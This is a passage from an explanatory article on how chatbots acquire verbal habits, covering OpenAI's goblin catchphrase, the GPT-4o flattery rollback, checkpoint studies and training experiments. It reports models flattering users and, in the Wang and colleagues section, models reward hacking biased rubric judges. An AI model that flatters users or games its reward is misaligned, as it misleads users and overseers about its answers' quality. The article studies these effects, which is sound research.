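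The parallel rise also affects how to interpret the figure of 78. If both rates grew by the same proportion, the ratio between them hardly changed during the training that OpenAI tracked, so the reward in that training can't explain most of the concentration in Nerdy answers. The prompt, the users who chose it or some earlier training probably explains more. The concentration correctly led OpenAI to investigate the Nerdy answers, but it is poor evidence of what the reward did.

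OpenAI says the evidence suggests that the wider habit came from the Nerdy training. Another cause that affected all answers at once, such as a second reward that also favored creatures, would have produced the same parallel rise. The Nerdy reward was the one that stood out in the audit, which makes another cause less likely but doesn't exclude it.

Experiments with small open models show that a habit can spread in this way, though it doesn't always. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used SFT, with no reward, to train models to mention goblins under one system prompt, then tested them under others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under the others. When the training prompt was the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt,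 with a rate of goblin mentions 61.9 percentage points higher than under the others.

The second result doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's explanation, because Zhao and colleagues measured a difference in percentage points, while OpenAI measured proportional growth. If the share of answers mentioning goblins outside the training prompt rose from 0.01% to 1%, that would be a hundredfold increase, but the gap could still be about 60 points.

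Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model has a default persona, which influences its behavior under every prompt. Training under a prompt that elicits something close to this persona would therefore change the model's behavior under all prompts, while the effect of training under a more distinctive prompt would be more limited to that prompt. Before training, they measured the distance between prompts in the model's internal activations. For Qwen3-4B, this distance had an average correlation of 0.72 with how limited a habit remained to the prompt it was trained under.

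A model's training history also mattered. When the researchers first taught a model the goblin habit without a system prompt, then trained it again under another prompt, the average gap shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8. This is partly expected, because the first round had already taught the model to mention goblins in ordinary answers. But the result suggests how a habit from one personality could become general if goblins also appeared in the training for ordinary conversations.

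### The feedback loop

According to OpenAI, they did get in. Developers often reuse a model's own answers as example answers for SFT, and this can create a loop:

1. The reward favors a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive tic.
3. The tic becomes more common in the answers the model writes during training.
4. The developer uses some of those answers for SFT.
5. The model becomes more inclined to produce the tic.

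Even weak selection can have a large effect when it is repeated over several models. Suppose 2% of a model's answers mention a creature, and those answers are 1.5 times as likely as the rest to be chosen as training examples for the next model. About 3% of the examples will then mention one. If each new model reproduces the rate in its examples and the selection stays the same, the rate passes 9% after four rounds. The KL penalty does little to prevent this, because it penalizes departures from the reference model, and a reference model trained on such examples already mentions goblins more often.

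OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, but it doesn't give a percentage or a comparison with the data for earlier models, so the finding is hard to interpret. It also doesn't report training a model on the same data without those examples, which would show how much they contributed to the model's use of the words.

The loop also makes it harder to find the source of a catchphrase from checkpoints. A model like GPT-5.5 could already have the habit after SFT, before receiving any reward, even if its SFT examples contained goblins only because a reward had favored them in an earlier model.

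### The remedies, and why GPT-5.5 still had goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward that favored creature words and filtered examples containing those words out of its training data. GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less after the personality was retired, but this was to be expected whatever the cause of the habit, since Nerdy answers had contained two-thirds of the mentions. If all the Nerdy users had switched to ordinary answers, total mentions would have dropped to about 34% of their previous level without any change to the model.

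OpenAI began training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. GPT-5.5 never included the Nerdy personality, yet it used creature words more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. This is good evidence that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt, but weaker evidence about how the habit had spread, because the two models may differ in many other ways.

Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them. The public learned of the instruction in the week after the model's release. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that the instruction was never to mention goblins, pigeons and various other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. OpenAI later published a command that removes the instruction.

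The same Codex prompt also prohibits some of the contrasts discussed in the previous section. Gizmodo's *Never talk about goblins* quotes a passage that forbids platitudes in which the model promises to do a good thing "rather than" an obviously bad one, or to do "X, not Y". OpenAI's account of the goblins doesn't discuss where those phrases came from.

An instruction like this hides a habit without removing it from the model. Changing the training should be more reliable, but OpenAI published its account too early to include results from a model trained after the fixes. The company changed both the reward and the data, so a later drop in goblin mentions wouldn't show which change had worked. The account also doesn't report two training runs that differ only in the Nerdy reward.

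Zhao and colleagues tested a different remedy, which allows a habit under one prompt but discourages it elsewhere. They used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under the "helpful assistant" prompt, while penalizing it for changing how it answered with no system prompt. The share of answers mentioning goblins under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt was 61.0%. But when they used a similar penalty in reinforcement learning, to stop a model from cheating on coding tasks, the penalty nearly eliminated cheating under the training prompt too. A developer who used it to confine a playful personality to one prompt might therefore lose some of the playfulness there.

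### Where did the first goblins come from?

Reinforcement learning can only amplify what a model already writes, and OpenAI doesn't explain why creatures first appeared in Nerdy answers. The published part of the Nerdy prompt doesn't mention them. One commenter in the Hacker News thread pointed out that engineers often blame "gremlins in the machine" for faults they can't explain. A model asked to sound like a playful nerd might well draw on this idiom from its training text. That could explain the first few gremlins, but the reward would still be needed to explain why they became more common.

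It is also unclear why the reward favored them. OpenAI doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward was a reward model trained on people's choices, an LLM judge with a written description of the personality, or something else. Before OpenAI published its account, the blogger Scott Alexander guessed that a couple of human raters "must have been really into it" and that training had overemphasized their feedback. A comment on the *Goblin Mode* post later said he was right. OpenAI's account supports the idea that training amplified a reward, but it doesn't mention raters. If an LLM judge produced the scores, training could have rewarded goblins without any person having preferred them.

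*Goblin Mode* shows how easily an outsider can be misled. The post reports asking five GPT models for a creature beginning with "G", ten times each, and GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. GPT-5.5 also mentioned no goblins in ten answers about what it would like to discuss in fantasy and adventure. The post treats such results as evidence against the habit having come from training on human feedback. But a one-word answer leaves no room for a metaphor, and if a habit appears in one answer in 200, ten answers will miss it about 95% of the time. GPT-5.2 named a goblin in five of its ten answers to the first question, so that question also failed to identify the model most notorious for the habit.

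More data from OpenAI would settle some of these questions. Bogdanovici, in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, lists the missing data, including absolute rates, confidence intervals and a breakdown by type of task. OpenAI's account also doesn't separate the effects of the prompt, the reward, the reused answers and users who had started talking about goblins themselves. Without absolute rates, nobody outside OpenAI can use the formula from the theory section to estimate how large the reward for creature words was.

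### Was the reward wrong to favor goblins?

The goblins may have made some Nerdy answers better. The Nerdy prompt asked for playful language, and OpenAI says a single "little goblin" could be "harmless, even charming". If Nerdy users enjoyed the goblins, those answers deserved their higher scores, and the reward wasn't biased in the strict sense. OpenAI reports no test of what these users preferred.

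The repeated goblin joke was more clearly a problem for people who wanted help with code and hadn't asked for a playful mentor. The Nerdy reward never scored the answers they received. A reward can therefore be reasonable for the answers it scores and still produce an annoying habit in other answers.

The goblin case is good evidence that a reward helped turn a word into a habit in a commercial chatbot, although without a controlled training run, the causal link remains an inference. Because the reward was for one optional personality, the case is not direct evidence about how OpenAI's general rewards score "delve" or "rather than". An outsider who blamed the goblins on a general reward model would have been right that a reward was involved but probably wrong about which one.

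### Flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI had traced an unwanted habit to its rewards once before, with weaker evidence. On April 25, 2025, it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more flattering, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed the update's combined changes had weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting flattery.

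For example, suppose the primary reward subtracts 0.10 from a flattering answer's score and the thumbs-up reward adds 0.30. If the developer gives the primary reward 70% of the weight and the thumbs-up reward 30%, flattery gains 0.02 overall (−0.07 + 0.09), so training will make it more common even though the primary reward still penalizes it.

OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and the company said each change might have contributed. It didn't report comparing the rewards for flattering and plainer answers to the same task, though it later made a comparison of this kind for goblins. But the thumbs-up reward came from ordinary users, so the flattery case is better evidence than the goblin case that people's own preferences can push a chatbot toward a bad habit. In a small trial before the launch, users seemed to like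 the new version, while some expert testers felt something was slightly off.

*GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who considers it risky to use thumbs-up data as a reward at all. The calculation suggests a more general difficulty, which is that the effect of a reward depends on the other rewards and their weights. In its account of the goblins, OpenAI identifies a reward that favored creature words, but doesn't say what its weight was or whether other rewards in the same training counteracted it.

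## Which stage of training produces the habit?

Researchers can trace a habit to a training stage by using the few models whose developers publish a checkpoint after each stage. They give every checkpoint the same prompts and look for the stage where the behavior changes. If a phrase is rare in the base model and after SFT but common after DPO, preference optimization is the likely source.

Comparing checkpoints from different training stages works best on a model with a strong catchphrase, but Tülu 3 rarely used "rather than" or the Mandarin "not X, but Y" at any stage. The larger checkpoint studies instead measure broader habits, such as giving the same answer as every other chatbot or flattering the user.

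### What a difference between checkpoints can show

The stages differ in their data as well as their training method. In the Think version of Olmo 3, SFT used about 2.3 million examples, all written by the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while DPO used about 200,000 pairs. If SFT changes the model more, the cause could be the method, the amount of text, or the habits of the two models that wrote it. Karouzos and colleagues compared Think with the Instruct version and found signs that the data matter.

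A training stage's effect on variety also depends on the stages before it. DPO probably removed little variety from Think because SFT had left little to remove. Instruct's SFT, which continued from Think's, restored a median of 40% of the variety that Think had lost, so the same method can reduce variety in one model and restore it in another.

Even the choice of scale can change which stage seems responsible. Suppose SFT and DPO each multiply the odds of a phrase by five, so their effects are equal in odds. If the base model uses the phrase in 1% of its answers, the share rises to 4.8% after SFT and 20% after DPO, and DPO seems to contribute more when the increase is measured in percentage points. If the base model uses it in half of its answers, the share rises to 83% and then 96%, and SFT seems to contribute more.

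The design is better for ruling out causes than for identifying them. If a phrase is already common after SFT, the model's own preference optimization can't have caused it, because that stage comes later.

### One-word answers

In the one-word census, Parikh gave each of the 105 models 96 prompts, eight times each. The measure of conformity is surprisal, which is −log₂ of the share of the other models' answers that match a given answer. "Oak" made up 95% of all the trees named, so it scores about 0.07 bits, while an answer that makes up one in 32 scores 5 bits. A small correction keeps an answer that no other model gave from scoring infinity. A model's score is the average over all its answers, and a low score means that its answers usually match those of the other models.

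Parikh then scored checkpoints of three open models against the answers of the 105:

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 5.88 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.82 | 3.74 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 5.92 |

In Olmo 3.1 32B, the drop of 3.44 bits during SFT means that its answers typically became about 11 times as common among the other models' answers. DPO multiplied this by only 1.2. The share of its answers matching the most popular one rose from 23% to 54% with SFT, then to 58% with DPO.

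A base model may not answer the question, and whatever it writes instead will rarely match another model's answer, so part of the first drop is unrelated to conformity. To avoid this problem, Parikh measured the probabilities that each model assigned to about six popular answers per category. The base models already ranked the most popular answer first in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. For Olmo 3.1 32B, the figure was 68% both before and after SFT, but the top answer's share of the probability rose from 44% to 58%. SFT taught the model to answer the question and strengthened its existing bias toward popular answers such as "oak".

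With the prompt "Pick a word", by contrast, the later stages of training made the favorite answer less common in Olmo 3.1 32B. Finished models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. The Olmo base model never chose it in 199 attempts, but after SFT it did so in 27 of 198, or 14%. The rate then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning.

Parikh searched Olmo's SFT data for "serendipity" and found it in 395 of 2.15 million examples. Some of these show a simulated tool that returns random words, and it returned "serendipity" most often, 21 times. Since a language model wrote the tool's output, the word may have passed from one model to another through the examples. But this is only a correlation, and Olmo 3 7B never gave the word in 50 attempts at any stage. That would almost never happen if its true rate were 14%, so whatever led the larger model to use the word didn't have the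 same effect on the smaller one.

The census also includes a case where later training made a large difference. DeepSeek built V3.2 from V3-0324 through further training and a new reinforcement learning recipe, without a new base model. V3.2 scores 3.23 bits, compared with 1.61 for V3-0324, and is one of the least conformist models in the census. Even if SFT usually brings the largest change, a developer's later choices can undo much of it.

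### Can example answers create a preference?

The "oak" result suggests that SFT mostly brings out what the base model already favored, though the "serendipity" result suggests that it can also add something new. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested this by changing the example answers. They trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the five topics they planned to test. The trained model still had a favorite image for four of the five topics, such as a river for time.

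They then added one metaphor for each topic. When the metaphor used the model's most common image for that topic, that image rose to 48–92% of the answers. When it used the model's sixth most common image, that image reached only 1–12%. Food metaphors, which the model had never produced for these topics, failed completely. After training on an example that compared time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers.

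Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify a preference but not introduce one. Their own follow-up weakens the claim that it can't introduce one, because the model did learn the food metaphor for time when they included five to seven copies, still less than 1% of the training examples. A sentence pattern that another chatbot overuses could easily appear in a larger share of the answers it contributes. The experiment therefore gives some reason to think that a model won't learn a quirk found in one or two example answers but might learn a catchphrase repeated across many of them.

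Base models can also behave like chatbots without further training. When Fortier and colleagues asked the Llama base model to complete a metaphor about time, the images ranged from a rubber band to a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same request, 87% of its answers compared time to a river. Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of their answers. The base models apparently associate an assistant's cheerful opening with conventional images.

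A base model could learn such associations from people's writing, but newer ones have probably also been trained on a lot of chatbot text. Qwen3 needed less prompting than the other two before its answers converged, and Fortier and colleagues suggest that its training text may have contained more chat-style examples, though they didn't examine that text. If they are right, a new base model could have learned an older chatbot's catchphrases before its developer collects any example answers, and SFT would only have to train it to respond as the assistant.

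### Flattery, stage by stage

Researchers usually blame flattery on raters who like to hear that they are right. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested that explanation on checkpoints of three small open models. One test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Another measures how often it sides with an opinion the user has just expressed, and a third scores personal advice for signs of flattery, such as validating the user's feelings or avoiding direct guidance. The figures are percentages:

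| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference optimization | Final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
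| Flatters in personal advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that preference optimization is probably not the main cause. It raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, and the SFT checkpoints already had at least 92% of the score measured after it. The advice test supports this conclusion best, since nearly all of the increase had happened by the end of SFT. The base models were the most likely to abandon a correct answer, so that weakness seems to come from the original training text. SmolLM3 complicates this somewhat, because an extra stage of training between base and SFT cut its rate to 24.5%, and SFT then more than doubled it.

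The 92% figure understates the effect of preference optimization on the opinion test because it counts from zero. A model that ignored the user's opinion would score about 50%, so a score of 85% is less than 92% of the way to 92%. The theory describes the effect of a reward in terms of odds, and by that measure SFT multiplied Tülu 3's odds of agreeing by 2.2 and DPO by 2.1. In Olmo 3, the largest increase came from the final stage of reinforcement learning, after preference optimization.

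The researchers also looked for flattery in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that represents agreeing with the user, then measured how strongly each dataset activated it. The SFT and preference data activated it about as strongly on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples, and the four datasets that activated it most in each model came from SFT. But the number of examples is a poor guide to their influence, since about 100 pairs were enough to teach a reward model to prefer lists. In all three families, the chosen answers in the preference data also activated the direction more strongly than the rejected ones, as the usual explanation predicts.

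None of these tests counts phrases, so they are only indirect evidence about wording. The advice test is the most relevant, because a model that validates a user's feelings will often do it with a stock phrase. Validation jumped during SFT in every model family. The highest-scoring datasets tended to contain words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun". This may mean that flattery tends to come with a particular vocabulary, or that the internal direction partly detects cheerful writing rather than agreement.

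### Loss of variety in preference optimization

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues showed in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024) that reinforcement learning from human feedback helped a model handle unfamiliar prompts but reduced the variety of its answers, both to the same prompt and across different prompts. The loss across prompts is more relevant to catchphrases, which users notice because they turn up in answers on unrelated topics. Most later studies, including the work on Olmo 3, compare answers to the same prompt.

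Later researchers have disagreed about which stage is responsible. Karouzos and colleagues cite one study of stories that found the steepest loss in DPO, and another of reasoning problems that attributed it to SFT. Parikh cites a 2026 paper by Mingyi Liu that locates the loss in preference optimization. Some of this disagreement probably comes from the teams using different data.

Reinforcement learning doesn't have to cause a large loss of variety. Karouzos and colleagues also tested six versions of Olmo 3 that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no SFT or DPO. These kept 93% of the base model's variety of meaning on average, although they were much less accurate than the full versions. In the Think version, reinforcement learning after DPO slightly increased the variety of meaning but made the wording more uniform on nearly every task. That stage used verifiable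 rewards and no KL penalty. The reward didn't include anyone's preferences about phrasing, but the wording could still be expected to narrow if training reinforces whichever of several equally good phrasings happens to be most likely.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When the researchers looked only at correct answers, over 90% of Think's loss disappeared on one set of programming problems, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions. A catchphrase rarely makes an answer incorrect, so it belongs with the loss of variety that correctness can't explain.

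### Imitating another model

An accidental experiment shows how quickly imitation can create a verbal habit. *Qwen3-4B with the AI writing tics trained out* (Kannike, 2026) describes an attempt to remove em dashes, "not X, but Y" and similar habits from a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. A "teacher", the same model with extra instructions and adjustments, answered 288 prompts. Kannike kept the answers with the fewest AI habits and trained a "student" to produce them without the instructions. The student then became the basis of the next teacher.

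After two rounds, the old habits had largely gone, but almost every sentence ran into the next with ", which" or ", so". These joins were 28 times as common as in the original model. The teacher had been instructed to connect sentences "with because, so, but, which", and the student learned to do the same from only 171 answers, without being given that instruction.

The figure of 28 is high partly because the original rate was low. The second student used about 1.4 joins per 100 words, so the original must have used about one per 2,000. It is also unclear how much of the increase came from the instruction. Kannike selected answers with a detector that penalized em dashes and short fragments, and a writer who avoids both may join sentences with "which" even without the instruction. In the third round, Kannike rewrote the instructions and began rejecting answers with too many joins. The rate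 fell to 0.3 per 100 words, but nobody can tell which change was responsible.

A model trained on example answers may also develop habits that the examples don't contain. *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that models trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fail to match the mix of words in their training text. If so, a developer could find no overused phrase in the example answers and still end up with a chatbot that overuses one.

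### A reward behind the examples

Kannike's selection step makes imitation and reward hard to separate. The student only imitated, but a score decided which answers it imitated. Similarly, mentions of goblins entered OpenAI's SFT data through answers that a reward had already shaped. A reward can also influence SFT less directly, when the examples come from another company's chatbot.

Suppose company A's reward model slightly favors a phrase, and training raises the phrase's frequency from 1% of its chatbot's answers to 10%. Company B takes 60% of its example answers from that chatbot and the rest from people, who use the phrase in 1% of their answers. If B's model reproduces this mixture, the phrase will appear in 6.4% of its answers after SFT. B's raters have no preference about the phrase, so DPO doesn't change how often it appears. A checkpoint study of B's model would correctly find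 that the habit arrived with SFT, even though most of it came from a reward model bias at company A.

Most of the evidence in this section comes from models trained partly on answers from other chatbots that had already gone through preference optimization. The example answers for Olmo 3's Instruct version, for example, came partly from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that much of the SFT data for their three models came from such chatbots and that they can't measure the effect. Their results are good evidence that the models' own preference data didn't create most of the flattery, but much weaker evidence that human preferences played no part in it.

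In a checkpoint study, imitation can also look like preference. Some developers build preference pairs by taking the chosen answer from a strong model and the rejected one from a weak model, without asking anyone which is better. DPO on such pairs makes the chatbot write more like the strong model, including in its catchphrases. A catchphrase learned this way would first appear during preference optimization, even if no rater or reward model had favored it.

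Parikh suggests testing the data by training an open base model with and without the synthetic examples that contain "serendipity". A similar experiment could trace a catchphrase back to a reward. With checkpoints of the teacher from before and after its preference optimization, a researcher could train one student on answers from each. If only the student trained on the later checkpoint's answers picked up the phrase, the teacher's preference optimization would be the cause, even though the student had learned the phrase entirely through SFT.

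## Training experiments that add or remove a bias

The most reliable way to test whether a reward causes a catchphrase is to change only the reward, train again, and see whether the phrase becomes more or less common. Unlike comparing training stages, this holds the data and the training method constant. Each reward needs several runs, because a phrase can also become common by chance, as Clark and colleagues' runs with different random seeds showed.

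Adding a bias shows how a reward can affect a chatbot, but a developer has to repeat a particular chatbot's training without the reward to learn what effect it had there.

### Planting a bias in a judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in an LLM judge and tracked their effect on training. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a judge scores each answer against a written list of criteria, so any bias in the judge directly affects the reward. They used Qwen3.5-27B as two separate judges. One scored the quality of the answer, and the other checked only for the planted feature, which added 0.5 to the score. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on the total but also recorded the quality score separately, so they could see when the total kept rising while quality stalled or fell.

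The researchers planted four biases, one at a time: for particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed layout. They tested each on instruction-following tasks and on health questions. The bias took hold in six of the eight settings, failing only for blessings on instruction-following tasks and for layout on health questions.

Wang and colleagues counted a habit as starting at the first step where the total had diverged from the quality score and the feature was common among high-scoring answers. On instructions, particular words started at step 116, the layout at step 301 and self-praise at step 478. On health questions, the three habits started at steps 68, 91 and 460. Particular words and blessings tended to start early and self-praise late. In five of the six runs, the feature became at least 40% more common over the next 100 steps. The ranges reported around these starting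 steps come from varying the thresholds, so they don't show how much a repeat run would differ.

The biases also reduced quality. The table gives scores on a benchmark that matches each kind of training task:

| Reward used in training | Instruction following | Health questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Quality score only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
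| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for a fixed layout | 27.3 | Didn't take hold |
| Bonus for blessings | Didn't take hold | 43.2 |

The bonus for particular words is the closest to rewarding a catchphrase. On health questions, the model trained with this bonus improved about a third as much as the model trained on the quality score alone. On instructions, it ended up worse than before training. The words themselves may have caused little of this damage, since differences in quality count for less in each update when a word can add 0.5 to an answer's reward.

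Some of the damage didn't show up on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares answers. The model that had learned to praise itself on instruction-following tasks scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the model trained on quality alone. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge is biased toward some of the same habits. A developer who relied on such a benchmark could miss the harm associated with a catchphrase.

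This is good evidence that rewarding particular words can give a chatbot a verbal habit. It is weaker evidence about slight preferences, because the bonus was large. The researchers counted an answer as successful if its quality score was above 0.5, so one feature could be worth as much as the difference between a useless answer and an acceptable one.

### Why some biases take hold sooner

A bias seems to take hold sooner when its feature already accompanies good answers. Wang and colleagues compared the odds of each feature appearing in successful and unsuccessful answers over the first 60 steps, before any habit had formed. On the instruction task, the ratio of these odds was 1.09 for particular words, 0.86 for the layout and 0.53 for self-praise, and the biases took hold in that order. The health questions showed the same pattern. With three biases per task, the orders would match on both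 tasks by chance one time in 36. But the features also differ in other ways, such as how often the model used them at the start.

How common a feature is at the start should matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues trained their model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another. An answer's advantage is the distance of its score from the group's average, measured in standard deviations. A formula in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), inspired by population genetics, gives the push that a behavior receives from each batch of answers:

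push = learning constant × share of answers with the behavior × their average advantage

Suppose answers with a phrase score 0.1 standard deviations higher than answers without it. If 1% of answers contain the phrase, those answers have an average advantage of 0.099, and the push is 0.00099 times the constant. If 10% contain it, the average advantage is slightly lower, at 0.09, but the push is 0.009 times the constant, about nine times as strong. A rewarded phrase can therefore stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly. This would also explain why the model never learned some planted biases. Wang and colleagues suspect that blessings in instruction tasks and the fixed layout in health answers were too rare for the model to discover in the time available.

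The formula for the optimal chatbot multiplies the odds of equally rewarded phrases by the same factor, however common each phrase was at the start. But if developers stop training well before the optimum, a common phrase may gain far more than a rare one with the same reward. An outsider who compared the two increases would wrongly conclude that the reward model preferred the common phrase.

The Beam developers found that a behavior's starting frequency and advantage together predicted how it changed during reinforcement learning better than starting frequency alone. They compared predicted and actual gains in reward over 318 training runs. They studied behaviors related to alignment, and a catchphrase might follow the formula less closely if it appears mainly in certain contexts.

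GRPO also makes a slight bias matter most on prompts where the answers would otherwise score the same. Suppose the model writes eight equally good answers and only one contains the phrase. That answer's advantage is about 2.5, whether the bonus is 0.5 or 0.01, because the bonus is the only difference between the answers' rewards. If the quality scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, however, a bonus of 0.01 adds only about 0.1 to the advantage.

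### Tracking a phrase from one checkpoint to the next

Shapira and colleagues' proof implies that a trait can spread without being rewarded itself. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation that biologists use for natural selection, the Price equation:

change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s) + average of (ω × change in s)

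Here s is how much of the trait an answer has, and ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with more of the trait tend to become more probable. The second term accounts for changes in the same answer's trait score during training, which might happen if the trait is a pattern in the model's internal activations.

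For a catchphrase, s is 1 if the answer contains the phrase and 0 if it doesn't. The second term is zero because an answer that contains "aren't just" contains it whichever checkpoint generated it. Suppose 5% of answers contain the phrase, and one step makes those answers 1.10 times as probable on average. The average of ω × s is 0.05 × 1.10, or 0.055. Subtracting the old share of 0.05 gives a covariance of 0.005, so the phrase rises from 5% of answers to 5.5%.

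This calculation needs two neighboring checkpoints but no access to the reward. A researcher samples answers from the earlier checkpoint, computes their probabilities under both checkpoints, and calculates the covariance. This would show when a phrase spread and how quickly, but not why, because the result is the same 0.5 points whether the reward model favored "aren't just" or the answers that contained it were more likely to mention nitrogen.

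Soubki and colleagues use the term "hitchhiker" for a trait that spreads even though the reward doesn't target it. They first trained a toy model to choose among 16 possible answers to each of 512 prompts, rewarding only quality. A trait that tended to accompany quality became more common, and one that tended to accompany poor answers became rarer. A trait that none of the answers had couldn't spread.

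They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the suggestions were right in 10% to 90% of cases, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. To measure sycophancy, the researchers checked whether a wrong suggestion made the model more likely to give that same answer. The Price equation's estimates closely matched the changes the researchers measured in separate samples.

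The equation is true by definition, so the match shows only that about 2,000 sampled answers per update are enough to estimate its terms for this behavior. A phrase found in 1% of answers would appear in only about 20 of those 2,000, so tracking a rare catchphrase would take many more answers.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces another framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which is meant to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team, which includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, verified the framework across several kinds of reinforcement learning. The paper is mainly about misaligned behavior, but a catchphrase is also a trait, and its frequency is easier to measure than that of most traits. OpenAI or Anthropic could try the framework on a catchphrase from one of their own models, since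 they have the checkpoints and the rewards.

### A preference hidden in the scores

In all these cases, the trait appears in at least some of the answers the judge scores. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested whether a judge can pass on a preference that doesn't appear in the answers. A small model, the student, wrote lists of numbers or invented syllables. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model, given a preference for one animal through either a prompt ("You love elephants...") or fine-tuning. The reward was the log-probability that the judge assigned to the list. The student never saw the judge's prompt, and the rules for the lists excluded the animals' names.

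For each run, Kim and Choi trained a second student from the same starting point under a judge that favored a different animal. They asked both students about their preferences and compared the probabilities they gave the two animals' names. This comparison cancels out what the two judges had in common, which was nearly everything. The animal accounted for only 0.4–4% of the judges' total effect.

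The experiment had 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals. Two failed a check on the lists. Seventeen of the other 46, including six in which the student had written only numbers, showed a significant shift toward the judge's animal after correction for the number of tests. In two combinations, Kim and Choi also removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed. The shift disappeared, which is strong evidence that this part caused it.

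The judges' preferences did have detectable effects on the scores. Judges scoring syllables favored strings that shared letters with their animal's name, while those scoring numbers favored larger or smaller ones, depending on the animal. Much of this size preference remained when "love" was changed to "hate" in the prompt, so it came mostly from mentioning the animal. If OpenAI's Nerdy reward came from an LLM judge with a written description of the personality, the wording of that description might have had unintended effects on the judge's scores.

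An audit based only on searching for words would miss such a preference. OpenAI's audit compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers that didn't. No list in Kim and Choi's experiment contained the animal's name, so such an audit would have had nothing to compare. A habit could therefore come partly from training tasks in which the phrase never appeared. To check for this, a developer could score the same answers with two versions of the judge and train a copy of the chatbot on each set of scores.

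The effect was small, though. A typical shift changed the ratio between the two animals' probabilities by about 7%, whereas "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT. In several of the successful combinations, the student's actual answers hardly changed. Kim and Choi also detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. By itself, a hidden preference like this is a poor explanation for a conspicuous catchphrase. It may matter more for broader attitudes, because judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers did change the students' answers.

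### Removing one bias can strengthen another

A developer who finds that a reward model favors a phrase can try to correct this by subtracting the phrase's bonus from the reward. Lamparth and colleagues argue that this can push training toward other features the reward model favors, an effect they call reward bias substitution.

Suppose a reference model uses "rather than" in 10% of its answers, "X, not Y" in another 5%, and neither in the remaining 85%. The reward model gives either form a bonus of 0.12, and β is 0.05, so each form's probability is multiplied by about 11 before rescaling. The optimal chatbot would use "rather than" in 44% of its answers and "X, not Y" in 22%. If the developer then removes the bonus for "rather than", that form drops to 7%, but "X, not Y" rises to 37% even though its bonus hasn't changed.

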